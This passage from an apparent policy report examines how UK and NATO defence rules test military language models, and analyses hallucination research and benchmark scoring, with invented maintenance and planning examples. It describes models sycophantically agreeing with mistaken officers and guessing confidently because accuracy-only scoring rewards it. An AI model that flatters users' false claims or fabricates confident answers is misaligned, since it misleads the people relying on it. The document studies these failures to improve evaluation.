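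*The UK's AI Principles*, on the same site, refers to a tool in Part 2 for identifying everyone a system might affect. It also includes questions for teams about how the system might fail, who would suffer, how people might misuse it, and what would happen if it weren't used. The last question is a good one because people can also die when a useful system goes unused. But a team could answer all of these questions without running the model.

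The Defence AI Centre has also published an AI Practitioner's Handbook. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, it has templates for model cards and for system cards, which describe the wider system around a model. The maintenance model's 22% would go on its model card, and the system card could record whether mechanics have another way to check a diagnosis. The handbook treats assurance as a repeated cycle, which suits products that developers keep replacing. Its material on law and ethics was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

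Teams can also use civilian guidance, such as the testing framework for the whole public sector described in CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) and released in beta in June 2025. The framework's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* expressly covers generative AI, including language models. JSP 936 requires defense organizations to review the latest government guidance and consider using it, even when it is optional. A team could therefore read the framework and decide not to use it because it doesn't suit a military project.

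The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has separate rules on generative AI in its *JSP 740 Acceptable Use Policy*, updated in December 2025, but they cover security rather than testing. Staff may use only the generative AI tools that the ministry provides or authorizes for work. They must not enter MOD information into public AI apps, and anyone who breaks the rules may face disciplinary action. The policy doesn't set out what evidence a tool needs before the ministry authorizes it, and its rules don't exclude a secure chatbot that agrees with users when they are wrong.

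### Practice since 2025

In June 2025, the MOD was asked in Parliament what assessment it had made of "non-deterministic" AI, which can give different answers to the same question, and its effect on training simulations and planning exercises. Pollard (2025), in *Armed Forces*, replied for the ministry that it might use such systems, including language models. He described JSP 936 as a robust framework for risks such as unpredictability but didn't report an assessment. He expected such uses to need robust assurance so that outcomes "remain valid and repeatable".

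Repeatability and validity are separate properties, and a language model can have one without the other. Suppose a staff officer tells a planning model that the enemy won't cross a certain river, and the model agrees in all ten runs. The result is repeatable, but to find out whether it is valid, the planners would need to run the exercise again with an officer who believes the opposite. If the model also agrees with that officer all ten times, its advice on the river is worthless.

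Four months later, the senior officers' first report described the MOD's responsible use of AI as at "a formative stage". Every organization reported a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, which the MOD called the most significant challenge. Over half of the organizations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. They also wanted more consistent contract terms for suppliers. The MOD acknowledged that it had not finished turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems.

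The report mentions no specific language-model behavior and gives no test results. Its purpose was to assess organizations rather than individual systems, so someone may still have run such tests. But readers can't tell from this report, the main public account of how JSP 936 works in practice, whether anyone has tested how a British military chatbot responds to a mistaken user. The shortage of experts is a bigger worry, because the directive leaves the method to each team, and those teams need people who know what to look for.

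Since then, the ministry has prioritized speed. In the UK Ministry of Defence's open letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), Defence Secretary John Healey and other leaders promised to try to make the most advanced models available as soon as possible at all levels of classification. They wanted staff to move away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". More use may well be good for the armed forces, but skepticism also leads a mechanic to check a model's answer against the repair manual.

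The same letter announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* says the taskforce is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. It is unclear whether it is also exempt from any part of JSP 936. Part of its job is to bring AI into military planning, where sycophancy towards a commander could do a great deal of damage.

Healey and his colleagues also promised a legal and ethical framework for AI, and joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". The work with the institute could do more for behavioral testing than another set of principles, because a central team could measure how often each model invents facts or gives way to a user, and pass the results to project teams that lack the experts to do it themselves. So far, the commitment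 is only to explore this. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a new government had since committed even more strongly to its ambitions for AI.

The MOD committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of version 1.1 is due by November 2026. The AGORA database of AI policies still listed that version in April 2026, under the entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, and no later version appears to be public.

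## NATO's AI strategy and its Responsible AI certification work

NATO started work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and planned to finish it that year. As of November 2026, it does not appear to have published one. The alliance's revised AI strategy covers generative AI, but the public version sets no tests and mentions neither hallucination nor sycophancy. Testing requirements for members' forces therefore come mostly from national rules, such as Britain's JSP 936.

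### Principles older than ChatGPT

NATO defense ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, NATO and its members "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop or consider deploying follows six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles apply to every type of AI, so they cover language models even though the strategy came out a year before ChatGPT.

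The reliability principle comes closest to a testing rule. It calls for AI applications to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested and assured within those use cases for as long as the system exists. This suits the vehicle-maintenance model better than a general chatbot like the one on GenAI.mil. NATO's 2024 revision describes foundation models, the large models behind most chatbots, as "multi-purpose".

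A headquarters could get around this by approving one task at a time. It might test a chatbot on summarizing patrol reports, find an invented detail in 1% of the summaries, and approve the chatbot for summarizing. The 1% figure would not apply if an officer then asked the same chatbot whether a river crossing will work.

NATO's governability principle requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that shows unintended behavior. Sycophancy is much harder to notice than a drone veering off course.

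NATO also promised to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. The deadline makes this promise useful, but it applies to NATO rather than its members, and a team could probably keep it by filling in a form without running the model.

### What the 2024 revision added

Allied leaders endorsed the revised strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO (2024) presented it as an update for recent advances such as generative AI. Breaking Defense reported in *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) that the full document was not public at the time. The full document may contain more about testing than the official summary does.

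In the summary, NATO calls it vital to use generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Its more specific worries are about how others use AI, such as to spread disinformation that could sway elections or demoralize troops. It accepts that emerging AI raises significant safety concerns, especially in military use, but its response is to influence international norms. That may do some good over the years, but it won't help a headquarters find out whether its own chatbot makes up information, such as bridge closures.

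The summary also mentions the technical and governance problems of using civilian products in a military setting. These would include value conflicts, but NATO doesn't go into detail.

The allies want "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. The allies plan to use test centers affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defense start-ups, which had 182 of them in March 2024. But NATO acknowledged that it needed to better understand which testers, safety bodies and certification services existed, and that it had yet to develop a baseline of best practices for testing AI.

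One sentence in the summary would support good behavioral testing. Test facilities, it notes, can examine AI "under a variety of technological, procedural and operational conditions". A test center could apply that to the maintenance model like this:

| Type of condition | Two versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Technological | The model can search the repair manuals, or it can't |
| Procedural | The mechanic asks an open question, or states a diagnosis first |
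| Operational | The truck is in for routine service, or its convoy leaves in ten minutes |

The three pairs make eight combinations, so 1,000 questions would produce 8,000 replies, which software can easily handle. The procedural comparison measures sycophancy if some of the stated diagnoses are wrong. However, NATO was describing what test facilities can do, and nobody is required to request this testing.

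Since then, NATO's visible testing has focused on drones. *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) reports that a range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing campaign in March 2026, and that a planned marketplace for counter-drone equipment will sell "NATO-tested" systems. The page lists no similar campaign for language models, but it is an overview and wouldn't include every test.

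### How far a NATO strategy binds its members

The six principles are a political commitment. In the 2021 text, NATO calls them a baseline for members, some of which already had their own principles, and leaves existing national obligations unchanged. The public versions of the two AI strategies neither penalize members that ignore the principles nor require them to report test results.

Members face more pressure to adopt AI than to test it. The 2024 revision calls for "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces through the NATO Defence Planning Process, which gives each member targets for the capabilities it should have. The revision has no equivalent measure for testing, so a defense ministry's delay in testing a chatbot would not be visible in the way a delay in fielding one could be. In 2025, allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technological products into their forces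 within 24 months at most. The plan offers members help with testing, including NATO "standards of approval", but its main aim is speed.

A later document is much clearer about who has to do what. In the Alliance Digital Strategy, NATO (2026) distinguishes three situations.

| Who | What the digital strategy means for them |
|---|---|
| NATO's own bodies | They "shall strive" to meet its objectives and apply its principles |
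| Member nations | NATO strongly encourages them to align with it where appropriate |
| Nations that join a shared network for consultation or NATO-led operations | Alignment becomes mandatory |

The rule for shared networks could be powerful, because an ally that wants to take part in an operation has little choice but to connect. But the strategy's main provision on AI is that NATO should promote and accelerate its use "with consideration for" the six principles. A country could consider the principles and still connect a planning chatbot without testing how it responds to a commander who is mistaken.

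The mandatory rule is meant to make systems work together, but connecting them makes untested behavior more dangerous. For example, a Polish headquarters might receive a summary from another country's model that includes an invented bridge closure. Its staff would have no error rate for that model and might not know that a model wrote the summary.

NATO plans to track the strategy with indicators such as the "operational effectiveness gains" from AI. None of the indicators it has named so far counts false or sycophantic outputs, though later plans are to include more detailed ones.

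### The standard that was due in 2023

In 2022, soon after the first strategy, NATO's head of data and AI policy, Nikos Loutas, described plans for a governing board, standards for process and technology, and tools that could "identify bias or can stress test models", according to TechInformed's *NATO future conflicts may be won or lost by AI*. Ministers approved the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board that October. Each member country nominates one person from government, a university, a company or civil society.

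The board first met on February 7, 2023, to start developing a "user-friendly" certification standard for AI and data projects. NATO wanted the standard to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", particularly on governability, traceability and reliability, and expected to complete it by the end of the year (NATO, 2023).

According to the board's founding text, its work will produce a process standard, which sets out the steps a team must follow rather than the result its system must achieve. For the maintenance model, it might require a written test plan, an outside reviewer and a record of known faults. A team could meet all three requirements without testing for sycophancy, or after finding a lot of it.

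A single process standard can cover both image classifiers and chatbots, and it doesn't go out of date whenever a developer releases a new model. It can also require behavioral tests, such as measuring how a model responds to a false claim. The board has not made public whether it has drafted such a requirement.

The founding text requires NATO bodies to comply with the standard "once issued". Until then, they rely on periodic self-assessments, in which the people who run an AI project judge how well it follows the principles. A project owner who wants to field a tool has a reason to rate it generously. Member countries may choose whether to use the board's products, and the board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

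Indirect but consistent evidence suggests that the standard is still unfinished or unpublished. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, slides from NATO headquarters, Nguyen (2024) listed policy milestones up to that year but did not include the standard, and warned that technology was outpacing "the development of rules and standards". An October 2025 copy of the NATO library's list of AI news included the start of the work but not its completion. The innovation page, updated on November 9, 2026, still lists the board and gives the same February 2023 start, but does not mention a finished standard. NATO may have completed one and kept it internal, but nearly three years after the deadline, companies that want to certify a language model have no public text to work from.

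### A toolkit that only insiders can read

In the fall of 2024, Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, told a conference that his team and NATO had jointly developed a NATO version of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. They based it on the original and matched it to NATO's principles and data life cycle, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. The NATO version was not public.

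The NATO toolkit probably wasn't designed for language models. Johnson's team was still writing the separate generative AI version at the time, so the toolkit may lack that version's questions on hallucination and calibration unless someone has added them since.

Johnson hoped that shared methods would let allies accept each other's certificates. He argued that if two countries' processes are aligned, a model that has passed in one may not need testing in the other. This would save a lot of duplicated work, but it would also make the alliance's loosest test matter most, because a vendor could take its model to that country first.

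Even equally strict tests would leave a problem. Suppose a model deserves to fail, but each country's test has a 20% chance of passing it by luck. If the vendor applies in five countries and needs only one certificate, the chance of getting one is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The calculation assumes that the five tests are independent, which they wouldn't be if every country used the same questions. NATO could reduce the risk by making vendors disclose every attempt, including the failures.

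A certificate based on tests in one language may also say less about how a model behaves in another. A model that rejects a colonel's false claim in English might accept the same claim in Turkish, particularly if its developer trained it mostly in English. This matters more for NATO, whose 32 members use many languages, than for a single army. NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which connects more than 6,000 scientists, would be well placed to run the same paired test in several languages and compare how often the model accepts false claims in each.

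### An air power center's article on language models

The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, which NATO accredits as a center of expertise, published a fuller discussion of hallucination in an article by one of its officers, a retired Greek air force colonel. The article is one specialist's analysis, not alliance policy.

Chochtoulas (2024), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Modern Warfare*, suggests using language models to compare courses of action, speed up intelligence analysis, and fill out understaffed enemy forces in exercises. He warns that they can produce plausible text that is "completely fabricated, or detached from the input or context", and can be overconfident about it. The causes he lists include poorly curated training data, unusual inputs, and the way developers train models to predict words. He also fears that biased output could lead to discriminatory targeting.

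His definition of hallucination leaves out sycophancy, which the article doesn't discuss. When a model repeats an officer's false claim that a bridge is open, its answer is grounded in the input, because the officer supplied the claim. One remedy he mentions is software that continuously checks a model's output, but it would miss this error if it only checked whether the conversation supports each statement. It would need to compare the answer with the patrol reports and ignore what the user believes.

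His main remedy is to keep a human in the loop, with the model as an adviser. But he expects that fast-moving combat against a strong opponent might make semi-autonomous or fully autonomous systems "inevitable". If 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an invented detail and reviewers catch 40 of them, the commander receives ten faulty summaries instead of the 50 that would arrive without review. A force that expects to drop human review under pressure therefore needs to know the model's own error rate, which a test of the model and its reviewers together wouldn't measure.

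Chochtoulas also worries that some allies might adopt flawed models for fear of falling behind. He knew of no public examples of military use when he wrote, but some appeared soon afterward.

### NATO starts using OpenAI's models

In March 2026, OpenAI was considering a contract to put its technology on NATO's unclassified networks, according to *OpenAI Looking at Contract With NATO* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. It is unclear whether that contract went ahead. On November 17, OpenAI announced work with the NATO Communications and Information Agency that gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Access comes through Daybreak, a program for vetted defenders who review code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes.

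The public accounts of the deal don't mention any testing before use, though The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* reported that OpenAI called itself "fully committed" to NATO's principles on responsible AI. The agency's head, Dylan Browne, said in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* that the agency would study token consumption, usage patterns and costs to help it compare products and make purchasing decisions. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) These figures wouldn't show how often a model is wrong. NATO may have carried out the risk assessment it promised in 2021 without publishing it.

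The scale of NATO's AI use makes prior testing more important. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. Most of those may be code that the models read. But if only 1% were output, reading it all would keep about 940 people busy full time, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Much of the output may be intermediate steps that nobody needs to read, so a sensible reviewer would concentrate on the conclusions, but human review still can't catch everything at this volume.

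Cybersecurity is one of the safer places to start, because people can check many of the answers. In a separate review of 27 software projects, two European Union bodies used several companies' models and other tools, Help Net Security reports. The projects' maintainers confirmed about 84 of the 88 reported flaws, a precision of 95%. Maintainers lose time checking any flaw that a model invents. Recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain.

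Sycophancy is more dangerous in this work because it can hide a real attack. Suppose an analyst believes a suspicious login came from a colleague and asks the model to confirm it. If the model agrees, the analyst closes the alert, leaving nothing for anyone to check.

The agency could test for this by giving a model the records of, say, 200 past intrusions, first without comment and then with an analyst's note that calls each one harmless. If the model flags 180 without the note and 150 with it, the note has made it miss at least 30 intrusions, or a sixth of those it had caught. The agency would also need to include some harmless logins, since otherwise a model that flags everything would pass.

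Testers should count refusals separately, because a defender often has to attack a vulnerability to confirm that it is real, and a model with ordinary safeguards may decline to help. Daybreak's vetting probably reduces these refusals, but NATO would have to run its own tasks to find out by how much.

At the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, run by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. News reports on the exercise don't include results from those evaluations. A future exercise could test for sycophancy by falsely telling half of the participants that a compromised server is clean and recording how many of their agents agree.

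## Hallucination as an accuracy defect or a model tendency

The Pentagon and NIST define hallucination as a kind of bad output. Their definitions don't cover the tendency that produces many of those outputs, which is to guess when the honest reply would be "I don't know". A program that compares models only by how many answers they get right can end up choosing the one that guesses more.

### The official definitions

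| Source | Wording | What a tester would check the output against |
|---|---|---|
| DoD's operational test manual | Content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" | The source the model received |
| The Pentagon's Generative AI Toolkit | Incidents of "inaccurate but plausible-sounding" output | The facts |
| Autio and colleagues, for NIST | Confabulation: false content that a system presents with confidence | The facts, the prompt and the model's earlier statements |
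| Britain's JSP 936 | "Credibly incorrect outputs" | The facts |

The British wording comes from a warning to operators, not a formal definition. The public summary of NATO's revised AI strategy doesn't mention hallucination.

The definitions disagree about some ordinary cases. Suppose six patrol reports describe a bridge as open, but it closed an hour ago. A summary that calls the bridge open is not a hallucination under the manual's definition, because it is faithful to its sources, but it is one under the toolkit's, because it is inaccurate and plausible. If a mechanic asks for a torque setting without supplying a document, and the model gives a wrong but plausible number, the manual's definition arguably doesn't cover the error. The number isn't nonsense, and there is no source for it to be unfaithful to. Yet this is probably what most people mean by hallucination. Two teams using different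 definitions could report different hallucination rates for the same outputs, so a contract that sets a limit on hallucination needs to state which definition applies.

A tester can apply any of these definitions to a single output without knowing whether the model had any basis for its answer or would have declined under other instructions. NIST's profile comes closest to describing a tendency, because it explains confabulation as a natural result of how models predict text, but it still identifies confabulation by the false statement.

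The tendency could be roughly defined as giving a definite answer without adequate grounds for it. Under that definition, a lucky guess would count against the model, but a wrong answer based on a faulty manual would not.

### Missing skill and missing knowledge

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that show why the difference between an accuracy defect and a model tendency matters. In the first, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The error came from a lack of skill, and a more capable model avoided it.

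They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. A model can't use reasoning to produce a birthday it never learned, so the only good answer was to decline, which the prompt explicitly allowed.

Some gaps in knowledge are unavoidable. The researchers show that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, the share a model gets wrong after its first stage of training should be at least the share that appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because those appear in the data many times. An army has many arbitrary facts that rarely appear, such as the part number of an old trailer's valve, which is in only one manual.

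This result applies to models before the later training that is supposed to correct such errors. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be very useful.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai's team argues that hallucination survives the later training partly because of how developers score their models. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, then:

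expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for declining = 0

Answering scores better on average than declining whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to choose the ones that make their models guess. The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth could give partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

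The Pentagon's documents use the same kind of scoring. The accuracy metric in DoD's manual counts a wrong answer the same as no answer, and so does MMLU, which the Generative AI Toolkit suggests for its performance Gate.

The remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to subtract points for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and declining still earns 0, then:

expected score for answering = p − L(1 − p)

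Answering pays only if this is above zero:

p > L(1 − p)

p(1 + L) > L

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. A model scores best by answering when its chance of being right is above *t* and declining otherwise.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed to answer (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, when its own formula gives 3. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure.

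An army could base the penalty for a wrong answer on the harm it would do. If a correct diagnosis saves a repair crew one hour and a wrong one wastes nine, the penalty is 9, and the maintenance model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. For a tool that suggests names for an exercise, the penalty could be close to zero.

The researchers want testers to state the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. They call this an "open rubric". Without it, a cautious model and a bold one each answer under a different assumption about what the tester wants.

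### Similar accuracy, nearly three times the errors

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark consists of short factual questions and classifies each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's companion article to the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
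| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

The last row is a calculation from the other three. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, which is two points ahead but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The ranking is also very fragile. With a penalty of *L*, the two models have the same score when:

22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, so L = 2/49 ≈ 0.04

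So o4-mini is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about one twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. It's hard to think of a military task like that, except perhaps brainstorming.

In the table, o4-mini gave a wrong answer on 99% of the questions it failed to get right (75 out of 76), and GPT-5-thinking-mini did so on 33% (26 out of 78). This ratio is much closer to a measure of the tendency than the accuracy score is, because it shows what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer.

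Less knowledge does not seem to explain why the newer model, GPT-5-mini, declines more often. Kalai and colleagues report that when they told both models how the answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. It had been declining some questions it could answer correctly, and it answered more of them once it was told that wrong guesses carried no penalty. An earlier comparison also suggests that a model's knowledge and its willingness to decline can vary separately. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the small models GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini both answered fewer questions correctly than their larger counterparts, but o1-mini, which spends longer reasoning, declined more often than GPT-4o-mini.

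These are OpenAI's figures for its own products, and they make its newer model look good. But anyone can check the basic finding by asking the same questions and counting the three kinds of reply.

### Frontier models with a stated penalty

The 2026 paper tests four stronger models from different companies: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions at each of four thresholds (0%, 50%, 75% and 90%), with the scoring rule included in the prompt.

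All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, which is worse than a program that replies "I don't know" to everything. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though the prompt set 75% confidence as the minimum for answering.

The researchers also tried a simple fix in which the model answers the question twice, compares the answers, and declines if they conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the fix reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have dropped it. With the scoring rule in the prompt, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where declining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Like metamorphic testing, the fix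 misses inventions that the model repeats.

This experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that the scores are the main reason models still hallucinate, because the researchers compared scoring rules only on finished models. They did not train models under different rules to see which ones guessed less. They also used each company's default settings, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the four models.

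Later models still seem to differ a lot. Live in the Future, a blog, gives hallucination rates from another benchmark, AA-Omniscience, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so 86% is not the share of all GPT-5.5's answers that were false. These figures are second-hand, so they give a buyer a reason to run a test but can't replace one.

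Varying the threshold tests the model's tendencies, because the questions stay the same while the stakes change. Kalai's team uses "behavioral calibration" to describe whether a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low, which the toolkit's calibration Gate does not measure. A program could run its 1,000 maintenance questions at all four thresholds in an afternoon, but none of the official definitions would lead a tester to do so.

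### Whether an error rate is enough

A practical officer might say that if the maintenance model's error rate is low enough, it makes no difference whether the errors came from guessing or ignorance. On this view, troops will ask the model about trucks, so testers should ask it about trucks and report how often it is wrong.

There are good reasons to measure a model's error rate on its intended task. SimpleQA's trivia questions have little to do with vehicle repair, and a model that gets 75% of them wrong may do very well with a repair manual. CJR's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* (2025) cites the hallucination research and similarly argues that AI companies' tests don't measure what matters in a newsroom. An error rate also improves on accuracy because it separates wrong answers from missing ones. But it needs to be reported with a second figure, since a model that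 never answers has an error rate of zero.

The trouble is that the error rate depends on how many questions the model lacks the information to answer, and that share can change quickly in a war. If *u* is that share, *e* is the error rate on the questions the model can answer, and *g* is the rate at which it gives a wrong answer to the others, then:

overall error rate = (1 − u) × e + u × g

In an invented example, two models take a test of 2,000 questions, 100 of which they lack the information to answer. Model A is very accurate on the other 1,900 but nearly always guesses on those 100. Model B makes more errors on the 1,900 but usually declines to answer the 100.

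| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on questions it can answer | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong on questions it can't answer | 90% | 14% |
| Errors in the test (1,900 answerable, 100 not) | 19 + 90 = 109 | 95 + 14 = 109 |
| Errors in the field (1,200 answerable, 800 not) | 12 + 720 = 732 | 60 + 112 = 172 |

Both models are wrong about 5.5% of the time in the test, so the officer has no reason to prefer either. Then the unit deploys with borrowed allied trucks that neither model has information about, and 40% of the questions are about those trucks. Model A is now wrong 37% of the time and Model B 9%.

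The officer could reply, correctly, that the test should have included the allied trucks. An overall error rate would be enough if testers knew the future mix of questions, but they usually don't. If they measure *e* and *g* separately, a planner can calculate the error rate for any mix, including one that nobody expected. Measuring *g* isn't difficult, because testers can ask about a truck that doesn't exist.

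Guessing is sometimes useful. A crew stranded under fire may want the most likely cause of a breakdown even if the model is only 40% sure, because trying something is better than waiting. The crew needs a model that guesses when asked and otherwise declines to guess, and a single error rate doesn't show whether the model can do both.

### Whether documents and human checks solve it

Many organizations try to prevent hallucination with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of documents for relevant passages and the model bases its answer on them. This method suits the manual's definition well because it gives testers a source to compare the answer with. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations.

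They also point out that searching leaves the incentive to guess in place, because ordinary scoring still rewards an answer when the search finds nothing useful. Searching may not help with mistakes in reasoning either. For example, a model can copy the size of a fuel tank correctly from a manual and then miscalculate the truck's range. Documents lower *u*, but testers still have to measure *g* for the times when the search fails.

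The other common safeguard is a person who checks the answers. Suppose mechanics catch 80% of the errors in the deployment example. Of Model A's 732 errors, about 146 get through, compared with 34 of Model B's 172. Checking helps with both models, but a model's tendency to guess still determines how many errors the mechanics have to find. The drawback of Model B's caution is that it declines 688 of the 800 questions about the allied trucks, so the mechanics have to find those answers elsewhere, though they at least know which ones to look for.

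The 80% is also probably too high for Model A. Its errors are concentrated on the unfamiliar trucks, which the mechanics don't know well either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that hallucinations are hard to detect when the model sounds confident or the user lacks expertise, and both are true here. An operational test could measure how many errors the mechanics catch.

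The same paper warns that errors can spread further when a model works as an agent, because its mistakes feed into calls to other software or into transactions. A mechanic may notice an odd part number if the maintenance model only gives advice, but if the model also orders the parts, a person might not check the number until they arrive.

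## Four meanings of bias in defense guidance

The official definitions of hallucination differ in detail, but all concern false or unsupported output. "Bias" is a much looser term with four meanings, and a model can pass a test for one meaning and fail a test for another.

| Meaning | What a tester measures | Reference | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | The average error over many cases | The true value | Estimates of enemy convoys run 10% too high |
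| Unfairness between groups | Gaps in errors or outcomes | Equal rates, or equal treatment of matched cases | Civilians of one ethnic group get more false alarms |
| Human and institutional bias | Skews in what people record or conclude | Independent evidence | A log of attacks covers only the roads that troops patrol |
| Political slant | Gaps in the help given to opposing views | Equal help, or the truth on questions of fact | The model argues one party's case better |

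### Bias as statistical error

DoD's operational test manual lists "bias, variance, and instability" among the things that tests of a model may track. The manual doesn't define bias, but the grouping suggests the statistical meaning, in which bias is the average error and variance is the spread of the answers around their own average. The two combine in a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

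Suppose a convoy has 100 vehicles, and two models each estimate its size from many reports. One always answers 110, so its bias is 10 and its variance is zero. The other answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so its bias is zero and its variance is 100. Both have a mean squared error of 100, but an analyst who knows the first model's bias can correct its estimates by subtracting 10, while there is no simple correction for the second model's.

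A test can also be biased in this sense. If testers use only clear, well-written reports, the model's score will be too high on average, and adding more clear reports won't fix it.

### The "equitable" principle

The use of "bias" to mean bias against groups of people comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles, which an advisory panel proposed in October 2019. The panel's "equitable" principle called on the Pentagon to avoid unintended bias "that would inadvertently cause harm to persons", the Department of Defense reported. CNAS (2019) linked the principle to the rise of facial recognition, and CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* linked it to biases that AI systems had already shown against various groups.

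The Defense Innovation Board deliberately avoided the word "fair" in its bias principle. According to its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage over its adversaries because that makes them less likely to start a fight. The board also thought the principle might apply less to combat systems, since the Pentagon already intends to harm adversaries in combat. But this reasoning covers only intended harm. A model that mistakes men of one ethnic group for fighters causes unintended harm to civilians, and the consequences are worst in combat.

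The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020 with different wording, promising to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the two lists just about identical, but "minimize" sets a lower standard than "avoid". The new wording also drops the reference to harming people, so it could cover a model that treats every group alike but overestimates the size of every convoy. The operational test manual later defined "equitable" AI as "fair" and unbiased, although the board had avoided the word "fair".

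Britain's JSP 936 is closer to the board's version because it ties unwanted bias to unintended harm. NATO's principle resembles the adopted American one. It calls for minimizing unintended bias in AI applications and datasets and doesn't mention groups.

### People, institutions and politics

NIST's risk management framework divides AI bias into three categories: systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions and society, and human-cognitive bias from how people think. DAGR, the Pentagon's guide for ranking AI risks, follows NIST in including human and institutional bias.

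Tests of a model alone can easily miss this kind of bias. If a unit records attacks only on the roads it patrols, a model that summarizes the log will describe the other roads as quiet. The summary matches the log, so a tester who compares the two will find nothing wrong. To find the gap, the tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on patrols, such as satellite images or hospital records.

Political slant became a Pentagon concern when the 2026 rules made model objectivity a procurement criterion. A test for slant can miss the other three kinds of bias. A model that helps both sides of a debate about military spending equally may still be wrong about convoys or unfair to villagers.

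### One model, two verdicts

In an invented example, a model summarizes 1,000 intelligence reports, each about a different village, and ends each summary by stating whether an attack there is likely within a week. One ethnic group lives in the 500 northern villages and another in the 500 southern ones. A week later, testers compare the warnings with what happened.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
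| Villages attacked | 100 | 20 |
| Warnings | 100 | 20 |
| Correct warnings | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 20 | 4 |
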